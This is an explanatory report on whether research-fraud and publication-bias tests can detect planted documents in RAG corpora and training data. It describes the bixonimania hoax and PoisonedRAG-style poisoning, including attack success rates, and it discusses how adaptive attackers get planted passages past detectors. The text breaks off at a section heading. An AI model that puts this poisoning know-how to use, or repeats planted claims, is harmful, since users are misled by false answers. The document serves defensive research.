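# Can methods for detecting research fraud and publication bias find manufactured evidence in AI systems' data?

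## Manufactured evidence and how a detector's errors are counted

Manufactured evidence means documents or data made to look like the result of honest observation when no such observation took place. Scientists have long dealt with it. Some researchers invent patients, and businesses called paper mills produce fake or low-quality papers in bulk and sell authorship of them. Meta-science, the study of how people do and report research, has produced statistical tests for both. It has also produced tests for publication bias, the selective publication of results according to their direction or statistical significance.

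AI systems have widened the problem of manufactured evidence. An evidence pool is the body of documents or data that a person or an AI system draws conclusions from. A chatbot's pool may be a company's files or a large part of the public web, which anyone can add to. A planted document is one that somebody adds to a pool to change what readers or models conclude from it. Meta-science tests might find planted documents, but they might also flag thousands of honest ones, and an attacker who has read about a test can try to pass it.

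### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly gives people sore eyes and discoloured lids after too much blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about it. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students, most of them in medicine, how a loose mention online can lead a language model to describe a full-blown disease.

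The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), reported a randomised trial. None of the three named authors exists, and the first author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals". Its "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The trial sorted participants into skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types numbered I to VI. The preprint credited its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery".

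Chatbots still presented the disease as real. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported this in *Nature* in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the answers. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that already named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström typed in only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. Both accounts quote answers but don't report what share of answers presented the disease as real, so they show that chatbots can make this mistake but not how often they do.

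The dates also suggest how the disease got into chatbots' answers. The first blog post went up in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint in late April. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so a chatbot that repeated the disease's name in April most likely found it through live web search. Later answers may also have come from training data.

The disease then entered the medical literature. In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), which described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". POM is periorbital melanosis, or dark circles under the eyes. The study drew on 250 patients at a hospital in India, and the invented disease appeared only in one sentence and one reference. A statistician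 could have checked every number in the article's tables without finding the false claim. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew the preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues on 10 April 2026, after it had been online for 23 months.

Anyone who read the bixonimania preprints would have recognised them as fake, and a real attacker would leave out the jokes, so they are weak evidence about how hard planted documents are to detect. They are better evidence that no step between the preprint server and the chatbot's answer checked whether the content made sense. More careful fakes are harder for such checks to catch. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study in *Lancet Digital Health* in which Omar and colleagues ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 language models and found that existing safety filters could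 not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones when the claims appeared in familiar clinical language.

### How documents get in

Most chatbots that search before they answer use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system has a retrieval corpus (the documents it searches), a retriever and a language model. The retriever converts the user's question and every passage in the corpus into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, often just five. The language model receives the question and those passages and writes the answer.

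A planted document can enter such a corpus wherever an attacker can write to its sources. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) list Wikipedia edits, fake news posts and malicious websites as routes, as well as insiders for a company's private files. They cite what they call a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. For the attack to succeed, the retriever must also select the planted document for the question the attacker is targeting, and the document must then sway the model's answer despite the other documents retrieved with it.

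Documents enter a training run much earlier. Developers gather text from many sources, strip out the page layout, filter and deduplicate the rest, and train the model to predict each next fragment. Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, put the usual size of such data at trillions of tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit with a free archive of web pages going back to 2008, which the Mozilla Foundation (2024) counted among the most important sources of training data for generative AI. Papers can also enter as PDFs, as in SciLaD, a training set described on Common Crawl's blog, whose builders ran scientific PDFs through open-source tools. A planted document can therefore enter as a web page before the crawl, as a paper on a server that a dataset builder harvests, inside a ready-made dataset that someone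 shares, or among the smaller sets of examples with which developers adjust a model afterwards. Published experiments have poisoned training runs with only a few hundred documents.

Poisoning means planting documents or data so that an AI system gives the answers or shows the behaviour an attacker wants. In a RAG system, a filter can examine the planted passage when the model answers, alongside the other passages the retriever chose. With training data, a defender can only screen documents before training, because afterwards a document's influence is in the model's parameters and there is no passage left to inspect.

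### The first standard demonstration

Researchers have tested most later defences against the PoisonedRAG attack. Zou and colleagues used three collections of questions with matching corpora: Natural Questions (2,681,468 passages), HotpotQA (5,233,329) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823). They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection and chose a wrong answer for each question. They then planted five passages per question, a few hundred tokens in all, without access to the retriever, the language model or the existing corpus.

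Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Without the attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. The attack worked about as well on seven other models, including GPT-4.

Those figures depend partly on the set-up. The retriever returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return more than five, genuine passages were included and the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects more generally that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct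 answer.

Later attacks need fewer planted documents. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question and reported success rates from 61% to 91% on the same three question sets. But they ran their main experiments on reduced corpora. For Natural Questions, they kept between 115 and 127 clean passages and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half the corpus was planted. Those rates therefore don't show how often one planted document would succeed among millions.

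An attack's measured success rate can depend on how successes are counted. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success whenever it contained the attacker's wording, and when they read the outputs themselves in this no-access setting, the two rates agreed to within about five percentage points. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a much larger gap when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the undefended outputs, but a second language model, used as a judge, classified only 35 as endorsing it. Presumably, some outputs mentioned the false answer alongside the true one. The choice of count can also change whether a defence appears to work. TrustRAG, a published filter, left the number of outputs containing the attacker's answer at 60 but cut the number endorsing it from 35 to 11.

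### Three kinds of trace

Forensic tests on research look for three different things, and a fake that leaves one of them may leave neither of the others.

Selective publication leaves gaps in the literature. Suppose twenty laboratories test a useless drug and only the one with a lucky result publishes. Its paper is honest and its data are real, but the literature is still wrong. Inspecting that paper alone would not reveal the problem, because the gap shows only across a whole set of studies, where the expected small studies with disappointing results are missing. Strictly speaking, this evidence isn't manufactured, since the observations took place. This pattern still matters for AI systems, because someone who floods a corpus with true but one-sided reports would leave the same gaps.

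Fabrication can leave numbers that no honest process would produce. Bixonimania's second preprint has an example that doesn't depend on its jokes. Its table sorts the 50 people in the exposure group into three skin types as 18, 22 and 10, and the 50 controls as 22, 20 and 8. The table gives a p-value of 0.21, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if skin type had nothing to do with group. A standard chi-squared test on the counts gives about 0.70. The abstract of *Bixonimania* also gives a total of 50 participants, while the table has 50 in each group. Checks like these need only the published paper, but honest people also mistype p-values, so a mismatch is a reason to ask for the data and falls well short of proof.

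A business that makes thousands of fakes reuses templates, images, references and software, so its fakes resemble one another. The best-known trace of this kind is the tortured phrase, a technical term garbled by automatic rewording, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Retraction Watch (2024) reported on a *Cureus* paper about the causes of cancer that shared its title and figures with a 2005 *Lancet* article and, according to an anonymous tipster, followed it sentence by sentence in such phrases. Such traces are the main lead against paper mills, which by recent estimates supply a noticeable share of the papers in some fields. They are of little use against a careful individual, because two preprints and two blog posts are too few to give an investigator much of a pattern.

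### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Every one of these tests makes two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of manufactured items that a test flags, and one minus sensitivity is its miss rate. Specificity is the share of genuine items that the test leaves unflagged, and one minus specificity is its false positive rate. Both describe the test on items whose status somebody already knows. A person holding a flagged document wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this one is fake. That is the positive predictive value, or PPV: the share of flagged items that are in fact manufactured. It depends on the base rate, the share of items in the pool that are manufactured, through a short formula:

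PPV = (sens × base) / (sens × base + (1 − spec) × (1 − base))

The numerator is the share of the pool that is fake and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that is genuine but flagged by mistake. For example, a pool might contain 10,000 documents, 1% of them manufactured, and the test might have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
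| Manufactured | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 90 out of 585, or about 15%, so more than five in six flagged documents are honest, even though the test has high sensitivity and specificity. Catching all 100 fakes would raise the PPV to only 17%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% instead would cut the false alarms from 495 to 99 and raise the PPV to 48%. When fakes are rare, the PPV depends far more on the false positive rate than on sensitivity, yet the false positive rate is the figure that detector developers most often leave out.

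The base rate depends on where in the system the test runs. Zou and colleagues attacked ten questions at a time, which put 50 planted passages among the 2.7 million of Natural Questions. If the same test ran over that whole corpus, it would flag 45 of the planted passages and about 134,000 genuine ones, so about one flag in 3,000 would be correct. If it ran only on the five passages retrieved for each targeted question, 96% of which were planted, almost all its flags would be correct. But a defender doesn't know which questions an attacker has chosen, and so has to screen the passages retrieved for every question. If one question in a thousand were a target, the PPV would still be under 2%.

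Developers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random fake above a random genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. But anyone who deploys the detector has to pick a score above which it blocks a document, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the chosen score falls in the right place. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) edited planted medical passages without changing their false claims, then ran their own detector on them. Its AUROC was still 0.953, but at its existing threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted passages. A new threshold, set to allow 5% false positives, cut the miss rate to 32%, but anyone making that change would first have to know that the old threshold had failed.

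### What a transfer has to show

A test built for research papers works on a retrieval corpus or a training set only if the input it needs exists there and its error rates still hold. Those rates must also hold against an adaptive attacker, who knows or guesses the detection method and changes the planted material to pass it.

The first condition rules out many cases because each test needs particular inputs. An arithmetic check needs sample sizes, means or test statistics, but the planted passages in PoisonedRAG make claims such as the name of a company's chief executive, which give the check nothing to recompute. A test for publication bias needs a set of studies that estimate the same effect, with a measure of precision for each, and few of the questions people ask a chatbot have been studied in this way. A planted clinical trial would supply both kinds of input. The condition therefore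 has to be checked separately for each kind of pool and each kind of lie.

An error rate measured on one pool often doesn't hold on another, even one of the same type. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented several published RAG defences and ran them on four corpora. One of them, DRS, uses clean documents to set a threshold that should wrongly flag 1% of genuine material, but in their runs it flagged 10%. At a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, that increase would lower the PPV from 48% to 8%.

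Estimates of sensitivity can also mislead, because they depend on which fakes researchers have available to test. In the research literature, these are fakes that somebody has already caught, which may be the clumsy ones. In RAG experiments, researchers make the fakes themselves, and these can carry a giveaway that a real attacker need not leave. Kumar and Sahaym found such a giveaway in the passages that PoisonedRAG's released code produces. When they removed it and changed nothing else, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions. The AUROC of RAGuard, the best published content filter in their comparison, fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. The defences were re-implementations, so the exact figures may differ for the original software. Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of such defences and found that 12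 did not report a false positive rate at the threshold used, so readers cannot calculate a PPV from them.

Detection also depends on the number of planted documents. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that uses retrieval scores. It intercepted 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the retrieved passages was planted, but none when five were. This is probably because a planted passage stands out less when its neighbours are also planted.

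The adaptive attacker is the hardest of the three conditions, and the one where meta-science helps least. People who fabricate data do learn from published tests, but many of the papers examined were written before the test existed, so their authors could not have prepared for it. Someone planting documents today can download the detector and try drafts against it until one passes. An attacker who knew how Kumar and Sahaym's detector worked got 97.7% of planted documents past it, and they do not present it as a defence.

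However, passing a test can make an attack less effective, so the test may be worth having even if attackers can pass it. To avoid the traces of mass production, an attacker can plant one passage instead of five. In Dahal and Xiong's undefended runs on HotpotQA, this reduced the number of outputs containing the false answer from 96 in 100 to 60. Their score-based detector was also good at catching single passages.

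## Tests for publication bias: funnel plots, selection models and z-curve

Researchers can't directly examine studies that were never published, so tests for publication bias rely on a pattern that the published studies would show if journals had printed everything. Funnel-plot tests use the relation between a study's size and its result. Threshold tests compare results on either side of the threshold for statistical significance, and z-curve uses the share of results that should have been significant.

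These tests all start from two numbers per study. The effect size is the difference the study found, often expressed as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard error is how far the estimate typically falls from the true value through chance alone, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Dividing the effect size by the standard error gives a z-value. A z-value above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to a p-value below .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

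### The funnel plot and Egger's regression

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with effect size on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis, arranged so that the most precise studies are at the top. As *Improving the error rates of the Begg and Mazumdar test* explains, the plot relies on precision growing with sample size. Large studies gather near the true effect and small ones scatter widely below them, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If journals print only significant results, a study with a standard error of 0.1 needs an effect of about 0.2 to be published, while one with a standard error of 0.4 needs almost 0.8. Small studies with modest results are therefore left out, which leaves a gap in one of the funnel's lower corners.

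Egger and three colleagues turned the funnel plot into a test in 1997. The analyst fits a straight line that predicts effect sizes from standard errors, giving precise studies more weight. The line is flat if the funnel is symmetrical and slopes if small studies report larger effects. A statistically significant slope counts as a sign of bias.

A slope can have causes other than publication bias. Small clinical trials, for example, may enrol sicker patients than large ones and so find effects that really are larger. The test can also miss bias that is present. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, simulated 300 studies of an effect averaging 0.30, then gave each nonsignificant or negative result a 50% chance of being removed. This removed 118 studies and raised the average effect to 0.36, but Egger's test on the remaining 182 did not detect the bias (p = .21).

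Egger's test also needs studies of different sizes. Renkewitz and Keiner (2019), in *How to Detect Publication Bias in Psychological Research*, simulated sets of studies of a nonexistent effect and suppressed every nonsignificant result. The test detected the bias in about 20% of these sets when all the studies were of similar size and about 60% when sizes varied widely.

An older evaluation, *Systematic Evaluation and Comparison of Statistical Tests for Publication Bias* (Hayashino, Noguchi and Fukui, 2005), reported a much better figure for Egger's test on Cochrane reviews of medical trials, a sensitivity of 93% at a false positive rate of 10%. But its reference standard was the judgment of people who read the funnel plots without knowing which studies were missing. The 93% therefore measures how well the test agrees with those readers.

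### Results around the significance threshold

If significance decides what gets published, there should be far fewer published results with p-values just above .05 than just below it. The caliper test, which Gerber and Malhotra introduced in 2008, compares the two counts. Without selection, a result near the threshold is about equally likely to fall on either side. If 40 results fell just below .05 and 15 just above, the analyst could treat them as 55 coin tosses, and a split at least that lopsided in favour of significance would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

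This test needs few assumptions, but a narrow window contains few results, and in a wide window the two counts may differ for reasons unrelated to selection. The test also doesn't use results far from the threshold, so it can't measure how much of a literature is missing.

A step-function selection model uses all the results. The simplest version estimates the average true effect, the heterogeneity (how much the true effect varies between studies because their samples, procedures and measures differ) and a weight for nonsignificant results. The weight is the chance that a nonsignificant result gets published, relative to a significant one, so 1 means no selection and 0.5 means half the nonsignificant results are missing. Software finds the combination of values that makes the published results most probable, and the analyst infers bias if the confidence interval for the weight lies below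 1. On the 182 studies that passed Egger's test, Bartoš and Schimmack found that such a model predicted the data 23 times better than a model without selection. It also brought the estimated effect back to 0.31.

That was a favourable case, because the simulation had removed studies the way the model assumes. The model takes true effects to follow a normal distribution and treats all nonsignificant results as equally likely to be missing. In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) simulated data that violated both assumptions. The true effects were skewed and averaged zero, and he removed half the nonsignificant results, with the chance of removal depending on each study's power (its probability of giving a significant result). The model estimated a weight of 1.20, as though journals preferred nonsignificant results. Its correction moved the average effect from 0.13 to 0.17,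 further from the true value of zero.

A selection model can also miss bias if its step is in the wrong place. A meta-analysis of 37 trials on whether comparing people with their peers changes their behaviour reported an average effect of 0.17. Egger's test gave p = .64, and the meta-analysis described publication bias as unlikely. Bartoš and Schimmack plotted the z-values and saw a drop at zero instead of at 1.96, which meant the missing results were the negative ones. The standard selection model, with its single step at significance, did not account for this either. When they averaged over a wider set of models, some with a step at zero, the bias-adjusted models predicted the data 440 times better than the unadjusted ones, and the estimated effect fell to about zero.

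### Z-curve

Brunner, Bartoš and Schimmack developed z-curve, which compares two percentages. The observed discovery rate is the share of published results that are significant. The expected discovery rate is the share that would have been significant if every study had been published, which equals the average power of those studies.

Z-curve estimates the expected rate from the distribution of z-values among the significant results alone. When studies with low power reach significance, their z-values mostly fall just above 1.96, whereas studies with high power often produce values of 3, 4 or more. The software finds the mixture of low-powered and high-powered studies that best reproduces the observed distribution, then calculates how many nonsignificant results that mixture should have produced. If the observed rate exceeds the expected one, some nonsignificant results are probably missing.

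Schimmack gives a simple example. A hundred studies with 50% power should yield 50 significant and 50 nonsignificant results. If half of the nonsignificant ones stay unpublished, readers see 75 studies, and 50/75, or 67%, are significant. The observed rate is then 17 percentage points above the expected 50%. The two rates also give the selection model's weight, here called w:

w = EDR × (1 − ODR) / (ODR × (1 − EDR))

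EDR and ODR are the expected and observed discovery rates. In the example, the formula gives (0.5 × 0.333) / (0.667 × 0.5), or 0.5, which correctly recovers the half that went missing. The same weight does much less harm when power is high. With 90% power, losing half of the ten nonsignificant results would raise the observed rate only from 90% to 95%, and the average effect would hardly change.

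### How often the tests err

In July 2026 Schimmack, one of z-curve's developers, reported a simulation of six bias tests under 5,184 conditions. He took the design from the study that he and Bartoš had used to validate z-curve. The conditions varied the number of studies, their sample sizes, the average effect, the heterogeneity, the distribution of true effects and the share of significant results that were false positives. Some simulated literatures had no publication bias. In the others he aimed to remove 70% of the nonsignificant results, either uniformly ("step" selection) or according to the studies' power ("graded" selection).

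The table gives part of the results for the two best tests. In each cell the selection model comes first and z-curve second.

| False positives among significant results | Studies | False alarms, no bias | Bias detected, step selection | Bias detected, graded selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 6% / 9% | 77% / 43% | 37% / 46% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 3% / 8% | 95% / 83% | 67% / 74% |
| 20% | 100 | 6% / 2% | 38% / 11% | 12% / 11% |
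| 20% | 1,000 | 1% / 3% | 58% / 41% | 21% / 33% |
| 60% | 100 | 4% / 0% | 37% / 7% | 5% / 6% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 8% / 2% | 52% / 34% | 7% / 33% |

With 100 studies, the selection model detects bias in 77% of runs when its assumptions hold. Graded selection alone cuts that to 37%, and adding 20% false positives cuts it to 12%. In the bottom row, under graded selection, the model flags 7% of biased literatures and 8% of unbiased ones, so a flag does not help tell them apart. Averaged across all the conditions tested, none of the six tests comes near the conventional target of 80% power.

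False alarms are rare, so a flag is often informative. If half of all literatures were selective, a flag from the selection model in the table's first row would be right 93% of the time. A clean result is much less informative. With 100 studies, 20% false positives and graded selection, 88% of biased literatures and 94% of unbiased ones pass the model's test, so a pass would lower the probability of bias only from 50% to 48%. Meta-analysts still often report such a pass as reassurance.

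Schimmack's stake in z-curve probably matters little for these numbers, because z-curve detects bias poorly too. His stake matters more for his claim that analysts should use z-curve to estimate the amount of bias instead of testing for it. Z-curve's 95% confidence intervals contained the true amount of selection 97% of the time, compared with about half the time for the selection model's. But he and Bartoš had earlier widened the intervals behind these estimates by five percentage points to make them reliable in all their validation scenarios, and the new test reused the design of those scenarios, so someone else's simulation might give a lower figure.

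Earlier work by people without that stake supports the pessimism about detection. Renkewitz and Keiner ran six tests, including Egger's, on 2,640 simulated conditions with between 5 and 50 studies each. The easiest case had no real effect, no heterogeneity and every nonsignificant result suppressed. Two of the tests detected bias there more than 70% of the time with only five studies. When Renkewitz and Keiner exempted 10% of studies from suppression and let the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, no test with an acceptable false-positive rate detected bias more than 30% of the time. That much variation is ordinary, since half the estimates of this standard deviation in a collection of 187 psychology meta-analyses were larger.

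Correcting for bias is even harder. Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, compared methods for recovering the true effect from simulated literatures with different levels of publication bias, heterogeneity and questionable research practices. Schönbrodt, in *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, reports that under publication bias, both ordinary meta-analysis and trim-and-fill found a nonexistent effect in close to 100% of cases. Trim-and-fill is a popular correction that adds imaginary studies to make the funnel plot symmetrical. Renkewitz and Keiner's results suggest that it fails because it underestimates how many studies are missing. When it took 600 studies of a nonexistent effect to produce 30 significant ones, trim-and-fill estimated that about 9 studies were missing instead of 570.

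Better methods can still give contradictory results. Carter and colleagues also analysed real studies of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. The average effect was −0.27 with a correction based on Egger's regression and +0.33 with a selection model, according to *Carter et al. (2019): Simulation #136* (2025), a post on Schimmack's blog.

### The dispute over p-curve

P-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons published in 2014, tests whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of significant results. Analysts examine only the p-values below .05. If there is no effect, these should be spread evenly between 0 and .05. A real effect makes very small values more common, while researchers who adjust their analyses until they get a significant result tend to produce values just under .05. When very small values dominate, analysts conclude that the studies have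 "evidential value".

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, advise against using p-curve. For three studies with z-values of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, the current version of the test gives a significant result, p = .048. If a journal rounds the last value to 1.96, the p-value becomes .198. The method converts p-values in a way that lets one result near the threshold cancel any amount of evidence from the others. They also show that strengthening the evidence in one study can change the test's result from positive to negative. A positive result justifies only the conclusion that at least one study in the set has a real effect, but users commonly take it as evidence that the whole set is sound. In the 186 papers they reviewed, 84% of p-curves came out positive.

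Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, broadly accepts that p-curve can show the four properties its critics object to, but disputes that they matter for real data. There is some evidence that p-curve can mislead on real data when it is put to a related use, estimating power. According to *is z curve just another p curve* (2026), a post on Schimmack's blog, p-curve predicted that 91% of the replications in a well-known project on psychology studies should have succeeded, but only 36% did. Schimmack promotes a competing method, but the gap is large, and he attributes it to the varied power of the original studies.

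### Invented studies leave no gap

All these tests check for selection among real results. A fabricator has no need to suppress studies, because an invented study can have any result. The table below compares two literatures on a drug that has no effect. In the first, honest researchers run many trials, and journals publish only the significant results in the drug's favour. These results average 2.34 standard errors above zero by chance alone. In the second, someone has invented eight trials, two at each of four levels of precision, with results placed evenly on either side of a false effect of 0.5.

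| Standard error | Honest trials, selectively published (average effect) | Invented trials (effects) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.10 and 0.90 |

In the honest column, the effect rises steadily with the standard error, and Egger's test would detect this trend with enough trials. The invented trials average 0.5 in every row, so the fitted line is flat and the p-value is 1. A common way to correct for bias is to extend the line to a standard error of zero. This gives the true answer of 0 for the honest trials but the false answer of 0.5 for the invented ones.

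Other tests do no better. A test for an excess of significant results would find none, because five of the eight invented trials are significant and a real effect of 0.5 would produce 4.7 on average. P-curve's main test would indicate that those five have evidential value, with a p-value below one in a million.

A fabricator might instead draw the results at random around 0.5. Egger's test would then flag about 5% of these invented literatures, the same share as for honest and complete ones, so a flagged literature would be no more likely to be invented than one picked at random.

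Cruder fabrication, such as inventing only small trials with spectacular results, might still leave a slope. The test could not distinguish those trials from honest small trials that journals had selected. Mixing fakes with genuine studies probably makes detection harder, because the two groups centre on different effects, which adds heterogeneity, and the tests lose most of their power when studies are heterogeneous. One large fake can also shift an average by itself, as a since-withdrawn trial did in meta-analyses of ivermectin for COVID-19.

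Someone could also flood a pool with true but one-sided reports. This does involve selection, but the tests can still fail to detect it. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) analyses researchers who use a result and other information to judge what the true effect probably is, then publish or withhold the result on that basis. In its example, a third of the published results come from effects that run in the opposite direction, yet the published test statistics have exactly the distribution they would have if every effect were positive and every result honestly reported.

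### Applying the tests to retrieved documents

A RAG system rarely retrieves the data these tests need. A passage from a clinical paper may contain an effect size, but the standard error may be in a table that the retriever didn't select. Even researchers who have whole reports run into this problem. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of machine-learning reports, could record only whether each report claimed an improvement, so funnel plots and related tests did not apply. The review instead compared how often preprints and papers from named venues reported improvements.

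The small number of studies is another obstacle. A retriever that returns five passages supplies at most a handful of results, and Schimmack's tests did not work well even with a thousand. Renkewitz and Keiner found that with ten studies and a heterogeneity of 0.3, every test detected publication bias in fewer than 40% of cases, even when the effect didn't exist and every nonsignificant result was missing.

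Retrieval can also create the pattern the tests look for. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, points out that a question phrased around a hypothesis is often closer in wording to abstracts that support it than to reports of null results. A bias test on the retrieved passages might then flag a shortage of null results that the retriever caused, even though the corpus was complete.

An operator could avoid some of this by grouping the studies in a medical corpus by treatment and outcome and testing each group in advance. But a flag would apply to the whole group, and a filter against planted documents has to identify which documents to remove.

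An attacker who floods the corpus with one-sided reports could escape even the group test by letting some disappointing results through, but this would weaken the apparent effect. In Renkewitz and Keiner's simulations of a nonexistent effect without heterogeneity, full suppression produced an apparent effect of about 0.50. Letting 10% of studies through regardless of result cut it to 0.15, and most of the tests then rarely detected the bias. With moderate heterogeneity, the apparent effect stayed at about 0.30 and detection fell below 10% for every test with controlled false alarms, so this attacker could evade the tests and keep more than half of the effect.

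### Measuring what models learn from

The tests are more useful for measuring how selective an honest literature is. Nobody is trying to evade them, whole fields supply hundreds of results, and the question is about the literature as a whole. Schimmack applied z-curve to 862 results on social priming, the claim that subtle cues change people's behaviour. It estimated that 23% of all the tests researchers ran were significant (the expected discovery rate), compared with about 42% of those they reported (the observed discovery rate). By that estimate, some 59% of the nonsignificant results were missing, though the confidence interval ran from none to 86%. If the estimate is right, a language model trained on those papers would be learning from a literature that reports a much higher success rate than the researchers obtained.

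Psychologists have also looked for publication bias without a statistical model, by comparing standard papers with registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, so publication bias may not explain the whole difference.

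Machine-learning papers show similar signs. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied research that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. They also found 82 articles that compared a neural network's speed with that of a conventional method. The network was faster in 76, but 60 of those used a weak baseline, such as an outdated method or one running at needlessly high precision. When they reran ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, the conventional method was faster in seven.

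McGreivy and Hakim also found a natural experiment. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, are known to be slower than conventional methods at this task, and they argue that the technique's users know this. Only 8% of a sample of 60 papers using it mentioned relative efficiency in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform conventional methods. McGreivy and Hakim present this as evidence of selective reporting but don't call it proof, and it covers only one subfield.

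Evidence from other parts of machine learning is mixed. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) examined papers that use DEAP, a dataset for recognising emotions from physiological signals. Only 4 of 21 papers acknowledged earlier results better than their own, and 13 left at least three better models out of their comparison tables. By contrast, *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) checked 1,122 cases in which AI replaced an existing scientific method and found no sign that papers reported computing costs more often when the AI had performed better (p = .81).

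Most of these findings come from counting claims, because machine-learning papers often report results without standard errors. Meta-analysis can help where estimates of precision exist. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) applied a bias correction to published results on how design choices affect language models' accuracy. The corrected effects were small, with the three largest between about 0.015 and 0.034. But the correction was based on only about six estimates per design choice.

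It is less clear whether a selective literature makes models overoptimistic. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of a literature's hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology he takes these as 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. He argues that automated research systems widen the gap when they retrieve, summarise and review papers, by an assumed factor of 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, or about 2.2. He roughly adapted those multipliers from findings in other settings, and nobody has measured them in a working system. Lee predicts that language models overestimate how often experiments succeed. Lee proposes testing this by asking models to forecast the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, but has not run the test.

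The closest existing test found the opposite error. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models real biological hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell, along with results from related experiments. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three-quarters of the time, but their probabilities were too low on average, and they scored no better than a forecaster who always answered 50%.

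This doesn't refute Lee's prediction, because Igoe and colleagues built the test so that exactly half the hypotheses were true. A model that expected most such hypotheses to fail, as they often do in unselected data, would look too pessimistic. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat. The models also changed their estimates by more than individual results justified, which could make a planted result too persuasive whatever success rate a model generally expects. Lee's experiment would test that general expectation more directly, because a trial registry also lists failed trials.

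## Arithmetic checks on reported numbers: GRIM and statcheck

Unlike tests for publication bias, which need a set of studies, arithmetic checks work on a single paper. They test whether its reported numbers could all be true at once. For example, a mean may be impossible for the given number of participants, or a p-value may not follow from the test result printed beside it. These checks can catch both honest mistakes and carelessly invented numbers, but can't distinguish between them.

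### Impossible means

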